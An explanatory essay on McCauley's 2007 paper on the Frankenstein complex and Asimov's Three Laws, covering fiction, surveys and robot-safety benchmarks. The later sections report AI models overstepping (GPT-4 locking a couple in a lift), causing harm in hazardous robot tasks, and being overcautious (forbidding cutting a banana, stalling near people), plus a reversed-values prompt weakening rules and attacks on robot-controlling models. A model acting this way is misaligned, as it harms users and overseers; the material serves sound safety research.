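# Lee McCauley on the Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

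## McCauley's paper and the fear of robots turning on their makers

"AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics", a 2007 article by Lee McCauley in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is about the popular fear that intelligent robots will one day attack the people who build them. The best-known answer to that fear comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who gave the robots in his stories built-in rules, the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. McCauley asked working roboticists whether real machines could have such rules. He argued that robots would not rebel in any case, and that the people who make them are responsible for safety.

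In 2007 McCauley did robotics research at the FedEx Institute of Technology at the University of Memphis. He had read Asimov since high school. On the University of Memphis page *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, he explains that the project began when he read Asimov's essays as an adult and found that Asimov fully expected future robots to have the laws. McCauley wondered whether anyone in the field had ever considered the laws as an engineering proposal, so he e-mailed a handful of researchers. Almost all replied, and none thought engineers could simply build the laws in.

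The work appeared in three versions. McCauley showed a poster at the 2007 Spring Symposium of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. He also wrote a workshop paper for the society, "The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Three Laws", and a journal article. His claim about the fear differed somewhat in each. In the poster he called it unfounded. In the workshop paper he predicted that public fear would be the biggest hurdle intelligent robots face. In the article he described it as a "deep-seated misconception of technology". A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, so they need separate tests.

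McCauley begins with the fear of intelligent robots, then turns to Asimov's response, the Three Laws, and to what practitioners think of them. He next argues against the idea of robotic rebellion. He ends by calling for robot makers to take personal responsibility and suggesting ways to build in safety constraints. These last proposals do not depend on his argument about rebellion, because a robot that never rebels can still crush somebody's hand, and someone has to be responsible for the injury.

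### The Three Laws as tool safety

Asimov used the First Law on its own in the story "Liar!" in May 1941. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he formally stated all three in "Runaround", which the magazine *Astounding* printed in March 1942. In paraphrase they run:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
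3. A robot must protect itself, so long as this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The ranking of the laws matters as much as their content. A robot that follows them will walk into a fire if someone orders it to, but will refuse an order to push a person in. McCauley also stressed to his correspondents that Asimov pictured the laws as mathematics hard-wired so deeply into the robot's brain that the robot could not break them, not as spoken instructions that it might weigh and ignore.

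Most readers know the laws as a plot device, since many of the stories test their limits in extreme circumstances. McCauley noticed that robots in the same stories rarely even seem to disobey, which leaves readers thinking the laws are nearly perfect.

Asimov expected real machines to have the Three Laws because, McCauley writes, he thought the laws only made explicit the safety measures that people put into any tool. A page from Aberystwyth University on the fear of technology reproduces Asimov's examples of knives with hilts, stairs with banisters, electric wiring with insulation and pressure cookers with safety valves. He asked his readers to consider a robot "as simply another artifact". On this view, engineers would not need a moral theory to make a robot safe, just as they don't need one to insulate a wire.

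The comparison works reasonably well for ordinary cases. People want a tool to be safe to hold, to do its job and, preferably, not to break, and the laws require the same of a robot, in that order. It fits less well in two respects. A hilt protects the hand without having to detect it, but a robot under the First Law has to identify human beings and foresee what would hurt them, and McCauley's roboticists saw much of the difficulty there. The second half of the First Law also amounts to a duty to rescue bystanders, which no ordinary tool has.

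Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, raise a different objection. If a robot's creator must install the laws to protect himself, then robots are dangerous in general, which is the idea Asimov wanted to dispel. They point to cars that detect obstacles and brake on their own, which protect people by design though nobody ever claimed that they needed Asimov's laws. This is a fair objection to the laws as a separate layer of morality, but it hardly counts against Asimov's underlying thought, because an automatic brake is the sort of safeguard he had in mind when he wrote about hilts and valves.

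### What Asimov meant by the Frankenstein complex

Asimov wrote the laws partly to counter the fear of robots, not only as a forecast. By his own account, from 1939 he wrote robot stories that deliberately fought what he called the Frankenstein complex, and he made his robots the servants and friends of humanity. He defined the complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots" and extended it to computers, since computers control robots. The complex takes its name from the plot at its centre, in which an artificial being turns on its maker.

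Because the Frankenstein complex is an "unreasoning" fear, a fear that rests on evidence is not a case of it, however strong. Showing that the public is afraid therefore doesn't establish that the public has the complex. In his poster, McCauley explained the term differently, as the fear people have of technologies that enter a realm they regard as God's. That is a hypothesis about the cause of the fear, and surveys can test it to some extent.

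Elsewhere Asimov was less dismissive of the fear than his definition suggests. A second Aberystwyth University page, on the fear of losing control, quotes him as saying that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases. That sounds more like sensible caution than a complex. Fire that warms a house can burn it down if it gets out of control, and an enemy can pick up a spear and use it on its owner. He thought the atomic bomb of 1945 marked the first time that many people saw a possible evil too large for any good to outweigh. He believed the underlying fear was of irreversible change, and in particular of being supplanted.

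The fear that robots will turn on their makers is easy to confuse with other worries about machines, such as the uncanny valley, which is a reaction to how a robot looks. The Japanese robot designer Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people feel more at ease with a robot the more human it appears, until it looks almost human. At that point the feeling drops sharply into unease, then recovers as the likeness becomes complete. Barthelmess and Furbach report two explanations. Almost-human robots may remind people of death, or they may disturb people by crossing the boundary between living and lifeless things. Neither explanation requires anyone to believe that the robot will attack, and a computer could be murderous without looking human at all.

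Fear for one's livelihood is another kind of fear. In the early nineteenth century, English workers, including the Luddites, smashed machines and even fought the army, and Parliament made destroying machines a capital crime. The machines that threatened these workers worked exactly as their owners intended. Finally, a person may conclude from how AI systems behave that there is some chance of people losing control of them. This estimate may be wrong, but it is not a complex by Asimov's definition, because the person has reasons for it and can change it when those reasons change.

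### The golem, the creature and the robot

In his workshop paper, McCauley called society's fear of self-aware automatons long-standing. How old the fear is remains open to question, because artificial beings in ancient literature are often benign. In the *Iliad*, golden handmaids with minds and voices help the smith-god Hephaestus in his workshop, and in the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor's ivory statue comes to life and has a son with him.

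The golem of Jewish legend is the usual candidate for an early robot rebellion. In the best-known version, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man of clay in the late sixteenth century to protect the Jews of the ghetto. The golem protects them until the rabbi forgets to deactivate it on the Sabbath, and then it turns into a monster. Barthelmess and Furbach think "Golem" would be a better name than "Frankenstein" for the whole pattern. But in St. Louis Magazine's *St. Louis Professor Minsoo Kang Tracks our Love-Hate Relationship with Robots*, the historian Minsoo Kang dates every version that ends badly to the late nineteenth century or later. In older versions, God approves of the work and the golem stays under control. Kang adds that the later tellers may have borrowed the bad ending from *Frankenstein*. If he is right, the golem is poor evidence for an ancient dread of artificial beings.

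In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature does turn on its maker. Sabl (2001), in *False Frankensteins*, quotes the line from the novel that best sums up the complex: "you are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Yet Shelley's creature is not evil from birth, as it tends to be in the films. Victor Frankenstein runs away from it on the night it first breathes, and other people reject it too. It then asks him for a companion of its own kind. Victor agrees, but he loses his nerve and destroys the half-made female in front of it. The creature kills his closest friend and his bride only after this. Read as a story about makers who abandon what they have made, the novel supports McCauley's fourth step, on the makers' duty, more than it supports the fear he wanted to calm.

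Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague on 25 January 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. As The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) points out, earlier creatures had done their damage on a small scale, whereas Čapek's robots destroy the human race. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* connects them with Henry Ford's assembly line and the threat to factory workers' livelihoods, so the fear of rebellion was linked to the fear for jobs from the start. By the time Asimov began to write, robots turning on their makers had become a conventional plot that he could write against.

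Szollosy (2016), who studies film and literature from a psychoanalytic standpoint, instead explains this line of monsters as projection in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*. A person who cannot accept some part of himself, such as his own violence, imagines that it belongs to someone or something else. That other then seems to be the source of the violence and becomes a persecutor. On this account, robot monsters embody what modern people dislike in themselves: cold calculation, industrial efficiency, scientific detachment, and beneath these an older appetite for domination. The audience fears the monsters because it suspects that it is becoming mechanical itself.

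Szollosy's best evidence is that film-makers keep producing gun-carrying robots on two legs, which would be about the least efficient way for a superior machine intelligence to exterminate humanity. He thinks the robots look like people because they represent people. *R.U.R.* also fits his argument, since it appeared just after a war that had mechanised killing.

McCauley and Szollosy agree that we learn little about actual robots from the monsters. McCauley sees the fear as a misconception to be corrected, and Asimov's laws were one attempt to correct it. If Szollosy is right, no safety feature will remove the fear, because people are afraid of a change in human life that may well be under way. A weakness of his reading is that it rests on novels, films and tabloid headlines. Projection is also unconscious by definition, so it is hard to say what finding would count against his reading.

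### What surveys have found

McCauley told his correspondents that the public has a general fear of intelligent robots, and that the media and Hollywood encourage it. Researchers in Britain and Japan have since tried to measure a similar attitude, drawing on the work of Frédéric Kaplan. He argued in 2004 that Western culture treats making human-like artefacts as a transgression in itself, a "Frankenstein syndrome" that Japan lacks.

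In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues began by asking 335 people, 130 in Britain and 205 in Japan, open questions about how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread and where their impressions came from. The answers about sources favour McCauley. Of those who named their sources, 63 percent cited only fiction and 9 percent only factual sources. The answers about feelings do not favour Kaplan, since about half of the British respondents volunteered nothing negative, compared with 29 percent of the Japanese.

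The group used such answers to build the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, thirty statements that people rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, in *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* (2013), gave it to 1,000 Japanese adults and to 146 people from Western countries recruited through social media and a university intranet. They compared the Western respondents with a Japanese subsample of similar age and sex, and sorted the statements into five groups based on which answers were correlated.

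| Group of statements | Western mean | Japanese mean |
|---|---|---|
| General negative attitudes | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| General positive attitudes | 4.97 | 4.29 |
| Principal objections | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| Trust in the robots' creators | 4.56 | 3.88 |
| Interpersonal fears | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The "principal objections" row is the most relevant to the Frankenstein complex. It covers the claims that humanoid robots are blasphemous, that people should not advance too far in such technology, and that robots will come to dominate society. Both samples disagreed with these claims on average, the Western one more strongly. Scores for general unease, which covered children, jobs, dependence on robots and robots with independent thoughts, were near the middle of the scale. The public was lukewarm about robots, at least in 2013. However, none of the questionnaire's statements is directly about whether robots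 will attack the people who made them.

Syrdal and colleagues still found some support for Kaplan in the pattern of answers. Westerners with more negative attitudes tended to have fewer positive ones (a correlation of −0.39), while the two were unrelated among the Japanese (0.01). Westerners seemed to be for or against humanoid robots in general. A taboo on creation could produce that pattern, but so could many other things, and a taboo is hard to reconcile with the low score for blasphemy.

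A better-controlled survey followed early in 2014. For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn had a survey company recruit 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties, with equal numbers of men and women. This time British respondents had more negative feelings. The countries did not differ in "root anxiety", which was measured by three statements about blasphemy and forbidden science. The average was 9.9 on a scale from 3 to 21, below the midpoint of 12. Root anxiety had almost no correlation with religious commitment (0.03). The researchers measured religion with a single question, so the result is not decisive, but it counts against McCauley's suggestion that people fear robots as an intrusion on God's domain.

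The comparison between West and East thus varies from survey to survey. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, had already found the Japanese significantly more concerned than others about what robots might do to society, contrary to the popular belief that the Japanese love robots. Barthelmess and Furbach may therefore be explaining an ease with robots that the Japanese don't have. They attribute it to Shinto, which holds that even lifeless things have a spirit, and to an industrialisation that raised living standards without a revolt by machine-breakers.

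Some of the answers fit Szollosy's account better than McCauley's. When the British respondents of 2011 listed tasks that robots should not do, 71 percent named work that calls for human qualities such as caring or judgement. Among the Japanese respondents, 38 percent worried about what robots would do to human minds and relationships. These people feared a colder society, which robots can bring about even if they obey every order.

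All of this predates the AI systems of the 2020s, and American polls from September 2026 show a far more worried public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. That more than half openly chose humans is a problem for Szollosy's account, since projection is supposed to hide the human source of the threat.

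People also have more ordinary worries about AI alongside the fear of losing control of it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 points). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver whose first concern is a round-the-clock train of self-driving trucks on his own motorway. These polls cover AI in general, and few of the systems people have in mind have bodies, but Asimov had already extended the term "Frankenstein complex" to cover computers.

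So the public does have the fear, and more strongly than surveys from a decade earlier suggested. Whether it is a misconception depends on how AI systems actually behave, which no poll can determine. The source of the fear has changed. In 2011 people drew their impressions mostly from fiction. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and Ortutay and Sanders report that even the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. A fear with that background is hard to describe as unreasoning.

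So far, public fear has not been the biggest hurdle, as McCauley predicted it would be. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, which would be surprising if their fear had been holding it back. Fear might still do so, since 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

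## Whether a robot can understand and apply the laws

McCauley bases his claim that engineers could not build the Three Laws on a handful of e-mails he exchanged with researchers he had met or whose papers he knew. He asked them how implementable the laws might be in future intelligent robots. His University of Memphis page includes five replies, from David Bourne and James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University, Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College, Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California and Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham.

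The views of five people chosen this way don't show what roboticists in general thought, and McCauley himself called the responses unscientific. He does not say how many people he asked. His e-mail also used Asimov's standard of unbreakable laws, which is so high that people were likely to answer no. But the small sample does not weaken the arguments in the replies. A more serious problem is that McCauley asked about future robots, while Bourne, Blank and Kuffner answered largely about existing ones. Kuffner wrote about what "computers today" deal with, and Blank about what "most robots" could not do. As a result, some of what they said is now out of date.

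### Harm, prediction and the fast-moving arm

Put together, the replies make an argument that none of the five states in full:

1. To obey the First Law, a robot has to tell which of its possible actions, including doing nothing, would leave a human being harmed.
2. To tell this, it has to recognise human beings, and it needs a notion of harm that its software can apply.
3. It also has to predict what each action would cause.
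4. Robots cannot do these things, and no programmer knows how to make them.
5. So robots cannot obey the First Law.

The Second Law raises the same difficulty, since a robot can't know when to refuse an order unless it can tell whether obeying would break the First. Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because a robot vacuum cleaner with no notion of people isn't applying a law even if it never hurts anyone.

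Kuffner's reply supports premise 2. He wrote that computers deal only with logical or numerical problems, and that "come to harm" is neither. A programmer can tell a robot arm to stop when the force on its gripper exceeds a set value, but nobody has such a value for harm. Blank said that most robots could not even recognize a person, which he thought was the easiest concept the laws require. The harder ones are harm, intention, self, other and self-preservation.

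Sloman's objection would still apply even if someone solved the coding problem. A parent who scolds a child fiercely, or forcibly holds it back from something dangerous, is behaving well, but if a stranger did the same, people might call it harm. The grip on the child's arm could be identical in both cases, so measuring it would not tell them apart. This is a problem with the word "harm" rather than with computers. Human beings have it too, yet nurses and judges apply the word every day without an exact definition. Sloman's example shows that a robot would need judgement, but it doesn't show that a robot could never have any.

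On premise 3, Blank held that a robot would have to reason about the result of each possible action and decide for itself whether that result would break the rule. Bourne thought that this has a limit in principle, because although a robot follows its instructions just as a computer does, whether a given instruction will crash a program or drive the robot through a human being is, "in the absolute", unknowable. Alan Turing proved a similar result in computer science in 1936, showing that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

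Bourne's example is a robot arm that is about to make a rapid move. A person may be in the way, so the robot should look first, but it may miss someone who is standing behind a crate or who steps forward a moment later. Looking is also an action. If the camera is mounted on the arm, for example, the arm has to swing round to point it and could hit someone. The robot ought to check the swing before making it, and that check needs its own check, in what Bourne called a "never ending spiral". At some point the robot has to stop checking and move, with some chance of being wrong. Checking for ever would not keep it within the First Law either, because the law also forbids harm through inaction.

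Bourne wrote that a robot may look for danger and fail to see it, "But look it should." His argument rules out an absolute law but not a duty of care. Human drivers cannot foresee every danger either, and nobody concludes that they cannot obey a rule against running people over. If premise 3 requires certain prediction, then nothing can obey the First Law, including people. If it requires only good prediction, then researchers can measure how well robots predict.

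### Interpreting a law and being unable to break it

Blank added that even a robot that had overcome all these difficulties would pose a dilemma. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, not from a set of easily understood rules. Engineers could tell it the laws in words, but it would follow them only about as well as people follow spoken rules. Or they could try to put the laws into the hardware, but they would not know the language of the internal system. He compared this second approach to operating on people's brains to stop them breaking the law, and asked how many millions of neurons the surgeon would have to adjust.

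The word "implement" in McCauley's e-mail can mean two things. Engineers might build a robot that can interpret a law, meaning that it can tell which actions the law forbids, or they might hard-wire a law so that the robot cannot break it. Either is possible without the other. The safety valve on Asimov's pressure cooker opens at a set pressure without interpreting anything, while an adult who understands the law against theft can still steal. McCauley asked about hard-wired laws, but most of the objections he received were about interpretation.

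*The Three Laws Revisited* (2009), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, raises the possibility that no robot could both understand the laws and reliably apply them, because any robot clever enough to understand them would be clever enough to get round them. Asimov knew of the danger. Without the First Law's clause on inaction, a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, which harms nobody while the robot can still catch it, and then not catch it. But the suggestion goes too far, because a clever robot would still need a reason to evade the laws.

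### Rules in English

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build in the laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, quotes the remark and argues that programming is no longer necessary. Engineers now control robots with language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can take rules in English. The engineer puts a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, in front of every request to the model. Nobody has to define "harm" in code, because the model has learned from its training how people use the word.

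To test how well this works, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of test questions. Some began as ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. An AI model proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote situations and instructions for the picture. Grasping the chainsaw may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table. Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard. A third group consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. People voted on which instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs.

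The researchers compared 339 constitutions, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each test twice. The second time, they added a paragraph telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still strictly follow its constitution. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human verdict.

| Rules given to the model | Normal prompt | Reversed values | Average |
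|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| The Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| The Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

Random answers score about 52 percent, so a model can interpret Asimov's laws to a useful degree. This is enough to refute premise 4 as Kuffner and Blank understood it. However, the models already had most of this understanding without being given the laws. Under a normal prompt, the laws add only 1.5 points to the score the model achieves without any rules. On the hospital questions, they raised the score of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6 to 92.0 percent and lowered Gemini's from 89.7 to 87.6.

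The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. Without a constitution, the model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which is a looser question than whether it violates a text. An instruction can be undesirable without breaking any of the Three Laws, which probably lowers the laws' score. The best constitution has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, while Asimov's three laws total 370 characters. Even with that constitution, the model's answers differed from people's on about one question in eight under a normal prompt.

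The amended laws bear on Sloman's point about vagueness. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model invent a case in which a rule goes wrong, rewrite the rule to deal with that case, and repeat the process. For the First Law, the model generated a case in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being. Under the amended law, the robot must minimise harm instead. This is surely closer to what people mean, but the amended laws scored lower than the originals after one, two, five and ten rounds. Perhaps each qualification gives the model more to interpret.

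The team also had the model judge live video. It would not let a user cut a hand with a knife, citing its rule against harming living things. It also once forbade cutting a banana, citing the banana's fragility, and objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers treat the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree, but forbidding someone to cut a banana shows a clear lack of common sense.

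*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example with more serious implications. GPT-4 played the controller of a lift, with the Three Laws as its rules, while police and health officials patrolled the area. It shut the doors and locked a couple inside to keep them safe. When the researchers later told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out under the same laws, on the grounds that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. GPT-4 had treated two adults much as Sloman's parent treats a child, and the First Law can be read as permitting that.

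The Google DeepMind group also made a companion test, the SciFi-Benchmark, from decisions that robots and AI systems face in science fiction. Models agreed with people's votes 79.4 percent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 percent with one. However, the models were again only judging described situations.

### From judging a scene to acting in it

To apply the First Law, a robot must do more than judge a written instruction. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested some of the steps involved separately, using ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the first benchmark. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, then predict what would happen if it told the grandmother.

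GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, correctly identified the injury in 92.3 percent of written scenes on average. They did worse at judging actions, scoring at most 74 percent on how an action would affect the risk and 66 percent on how severe an injury to expect afterwards. These results seem to support Blank, who listed the concepts a robot needs and then wrote that "the hard part" was to reason with them about possible actions.

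The models also had trouble with the limits of the robot's body. Jindal and colleagues gave them rules such as a maximum load of ten kilograms per arm, showed them a picture, and asked them to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 percent of the answers broke the stated rule. Training can reduce these errors. After the team trained another Gemini model on only 200 extra examples, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models.

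Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones can control a robot arm directly. In *LEASH* (November 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested six of the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a physical robot. The models had to carry out the tasks, not just comment on them. In one task, a user asks the robot to move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board and then to put it in the user's hands. The share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 9.06 to 76.92 percent.

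The researchers designed the tasks to be hazardous, so these rates do not predict how often a robot would cause harm on an ordinary day. They counted potential as well as actual harm, for example when a robot carried a knife over someone's hand, and they included damage to property. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water when ordered to put it there. A robot under the Three Laws would have to obey that order, unless ruining a phone counts as harming its owner. Even at the lowest rate, though, about one run in eleven caused or risked harm, which is far too many for a machine that hands people hot pans.

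Some of the models were instead so cautious when people were near the physical robot that they struggled to complete the task, though they had no such trouble in similar simulated scenes. A robot this cautious may injure nobody but be useless to a person who needs its help.

Bourne's advice to look before acting is now built into Google's latest planning model for robots. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks for a human when it is uncertain. Asking a human is a sensible way out of Bourne's spiral, provided the robot can tell when it is uncertain.

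### What a rule in a prompt can guarantee

All these results concern interpretation. A constitution is text in a prompt, which is much less firm than what Asimov had in mind, and other text in the same prompt can weaken it. In an experiment by Sermanet and colleagues, a single paragraph about reversed values cut the Three Laws' score from 85.1 to 65.1 percent, even though that paragraph included an instruction to follow the constitution.

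Sermanet and colleagues report that earlier researchers had repeatedly probed models controlling robots until they gave an undesirable command, and that every attack succeeded. Sermanet and colleagues propose a second model, out of the user's reach, that checks each command before the robot carries it out. They tested it on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving vehicle, such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker caught five of the seven with a four-law version of Asimov's rules and all seven with an amended version. It also caught all seven without any such rules when the researchers had it reason step by step and warned it about trickery. Seven cases are too few to rank these methods, but the results suggest that an independent check may matter more than the wording of the laws.

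There are also attacks that no rule can stop. Suppose someone tells a robot to deliver a cake to a certain person, but the package is really a bomb. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution cannot help if the robot has no trustworthy way of finding out. A hard-wired First Law would not help either, because the robot would not know that delivering the package broke the law. Bourne's limit on what a robot can know therefore applies even to Asimov's design. Sermanet and colleagues similarly conclude that no perfect constitution exists, because nobody can fully predict the future.

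Engineers can enforce some rules strictly. Zhu and colleagues describe older safety methods that limit a robot's force, speed and distance from people, and that keep it within a set of safe states while it runs. These rules are numerical, which is what Kuffner said a computer needs. But a robot arm can obey all of them, follow a path free of collisions, and still put an electrical device in water. Rules about harm itself depend on a model's interpretation, so engineers can't enforce them as strictly.

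Google DeepMind does not present its models as having hard-wired laws. Its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because good behaviour under test conditions does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the planning model that halts when people come near, forbids customers to use the model in healthcare, transport or any other work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property.

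## Whether the laws conflict, and whether robots should be bound by them

A robot that understood every word of the Three Laws could still be unable to obey them, because they can make demands that no single action meets. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* describes such a case from "Runaround". A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium on Mercury, but a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot. When Speedy retreats, the danger recedes and it turns back to follow the order, so it ends up going round in circles.

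Speedy circles because Asimov's robots don't apply the ranking of the laws strictly. If they did, obedience would come before self-protection, and Speedy would go for the selenium whatever the risk to itself. Instead, each law acts on the robot's brain with a strength that depends on the circumstances. Roger Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, treats the stories as a thought experiment about a design. His *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) explains that Speedy's order is weak and its tendency to protect itself is strong. At a certain distance from the danger the two are equal, and Speedy circles at that distance. Clarke compares the robot to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay.

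A strict ranking of the laws would have ended Speedy's circling, but then any casual order could send an expensive robot to its destruction. If the laws have strengths instead, they can cancel out. Speedy's human custodians rescue the mission by putting themselves in danger and telling the robot that they will die without the selenium, which brings in the First Law. Speedy would never have got stuck if it had known that they needed the selenium all along, so part of the fault lay in the robot's lack of knowledge rather than in the laws.

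Ranking the laws doesn't help when a single law conflicts with itself, as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave small wheeled robots a simple model of the consequences of their actions and a rule resembling the First Law. Other robots, standing in for people, headed towards a hole. Winfield (2025) recalls that when only one robot was in danger, the rescuer saved it in every run. Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield* reports that when two were in danger, the rescuer sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in several runs it went back and forth between them until both were lost.

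This kind of indecision is fairly easy to fix. Clarke suggests that a robot should recognise a deadlock and choose arbitrarily, and a robot in one of Asimov's later novels does so and then sticks to its choice. An arbitrary choice is defensible if the two people are in equal danger. But if one will probably die and the other will probably break a wrist, the robot has to compare the harms, and the laws include no method for doing so.

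### Weighing one harm against another

In his reply on McCauley's University of Memphis page, Sloman pointed out that preventing harm to one person can harm another, and that what is good for someone now may be bad for them later. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the benefit and harm they produce, encountered these conflicts long ago. Sloman knew that Asimov had noticed them too, but the wording of the laws doesn't resolve them.

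Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient open would cause immediate harm. But refusing would allow later harm, which the First Law's inaction clause also forbids. Read literally, the law therefore forbids both options. In Asimov's later novels, harm done by acting generally outweighs harm done by inaction when the two are roughly equal. A surgical cut is far less harmful than death, so the robot should operate even under this rule.

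Amending the law to "minimize harm" leads to the same answer more directly. Suppose the patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the operation and a 5 percent chance of dying during it. The robot weighs the risk of not operating against the risk, pain and scar of surgery, and operates. For this patient, the amended law is plainly better than the original.

It also demands much more of the robot. In a less clear-cut case, the robot has to compare pain, disability and death, and decide how much a harm in ten years counts against a harm today. It needs the probability of each harm as well. Clarke asks how a robot should weigh a high chance of a small injury to one person against a low chance of a serious injury to another, and he points out that such probabilities are mostly estimates based on somebody's judgement.

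Another question is whose harm counts. Clarke imagines a dying patient who volunteers for euthanasia so that surgeons can use the organs to save several others. The original First Law would probably make a robot intervene to stop this. A robot that only minimised total harm would help the surgeons, even if the patient had not volunteered. It would also have no reason to respect a patient who refused surgery, since an order to stop comes under the Second Law, which gives way to the First. Sermanet and colleagues themselves warn that a goal such as maximising the benefit to humanity could hurt individuals unnecessarily. The amendment therefore needs further rules about consent and about sacrificing one person for others, and these can conflict with it. When Sermanet and colleagues merged long lists of rules into a constitution, they tried to admit a new rule only if it introduced no ethical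 conflict, but they still list conflicts between rules among the method's limitations.

Asimov's fiction moved in the same direction. In several stories a robot may injure one person to save more, and in one the robots consider only the number of people, because judging their talent or usefulness would take too long for the robots to act. In a 1985 novel he added a "Zeroth Law", which places humanity as a whole above any individual. A roboticist in the novel objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. A character in an earlier book had joked cynically that the First Law lets a robot hurt people as long as it can find an argument that they will be better off in the end.

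### Whether safety fits a ranked list

Matarić told McCauley that, in practice, the control software that deals with safety is complex and distributed, and "not so easily broken down into a hierarchy of rules". A robot might have a force limit in its gripper, obstacle detection in its navigation and an emergency stop on its power supply, with no single set of rules governing all three. She wrote that every roboticist knows Asimov's laws but that robotics textbooks don't include them. She still called the laws' aims a priority for any robot that interacts with people.

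Her reply describes how engineers build robots, and it doesn't rule out adding a ranked list on top. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an "Ethical Layer" that supplements a robot's existing controller. The layer predicts the outcomes of possible actions and evaluates them against a set of rules. In four experiments, a humanoid robot with Asimov's laws in this layer kept a second humanoid, standing in for a person, from coming to harm. The experiments show that the structure is possible, though the staged scenes were much simpler than a busy kitchen. Clarke's analysis also suggests that a separate layer would make it easier for people to replace a robot's values when their own change, which is hard if those values are scattered across its software.

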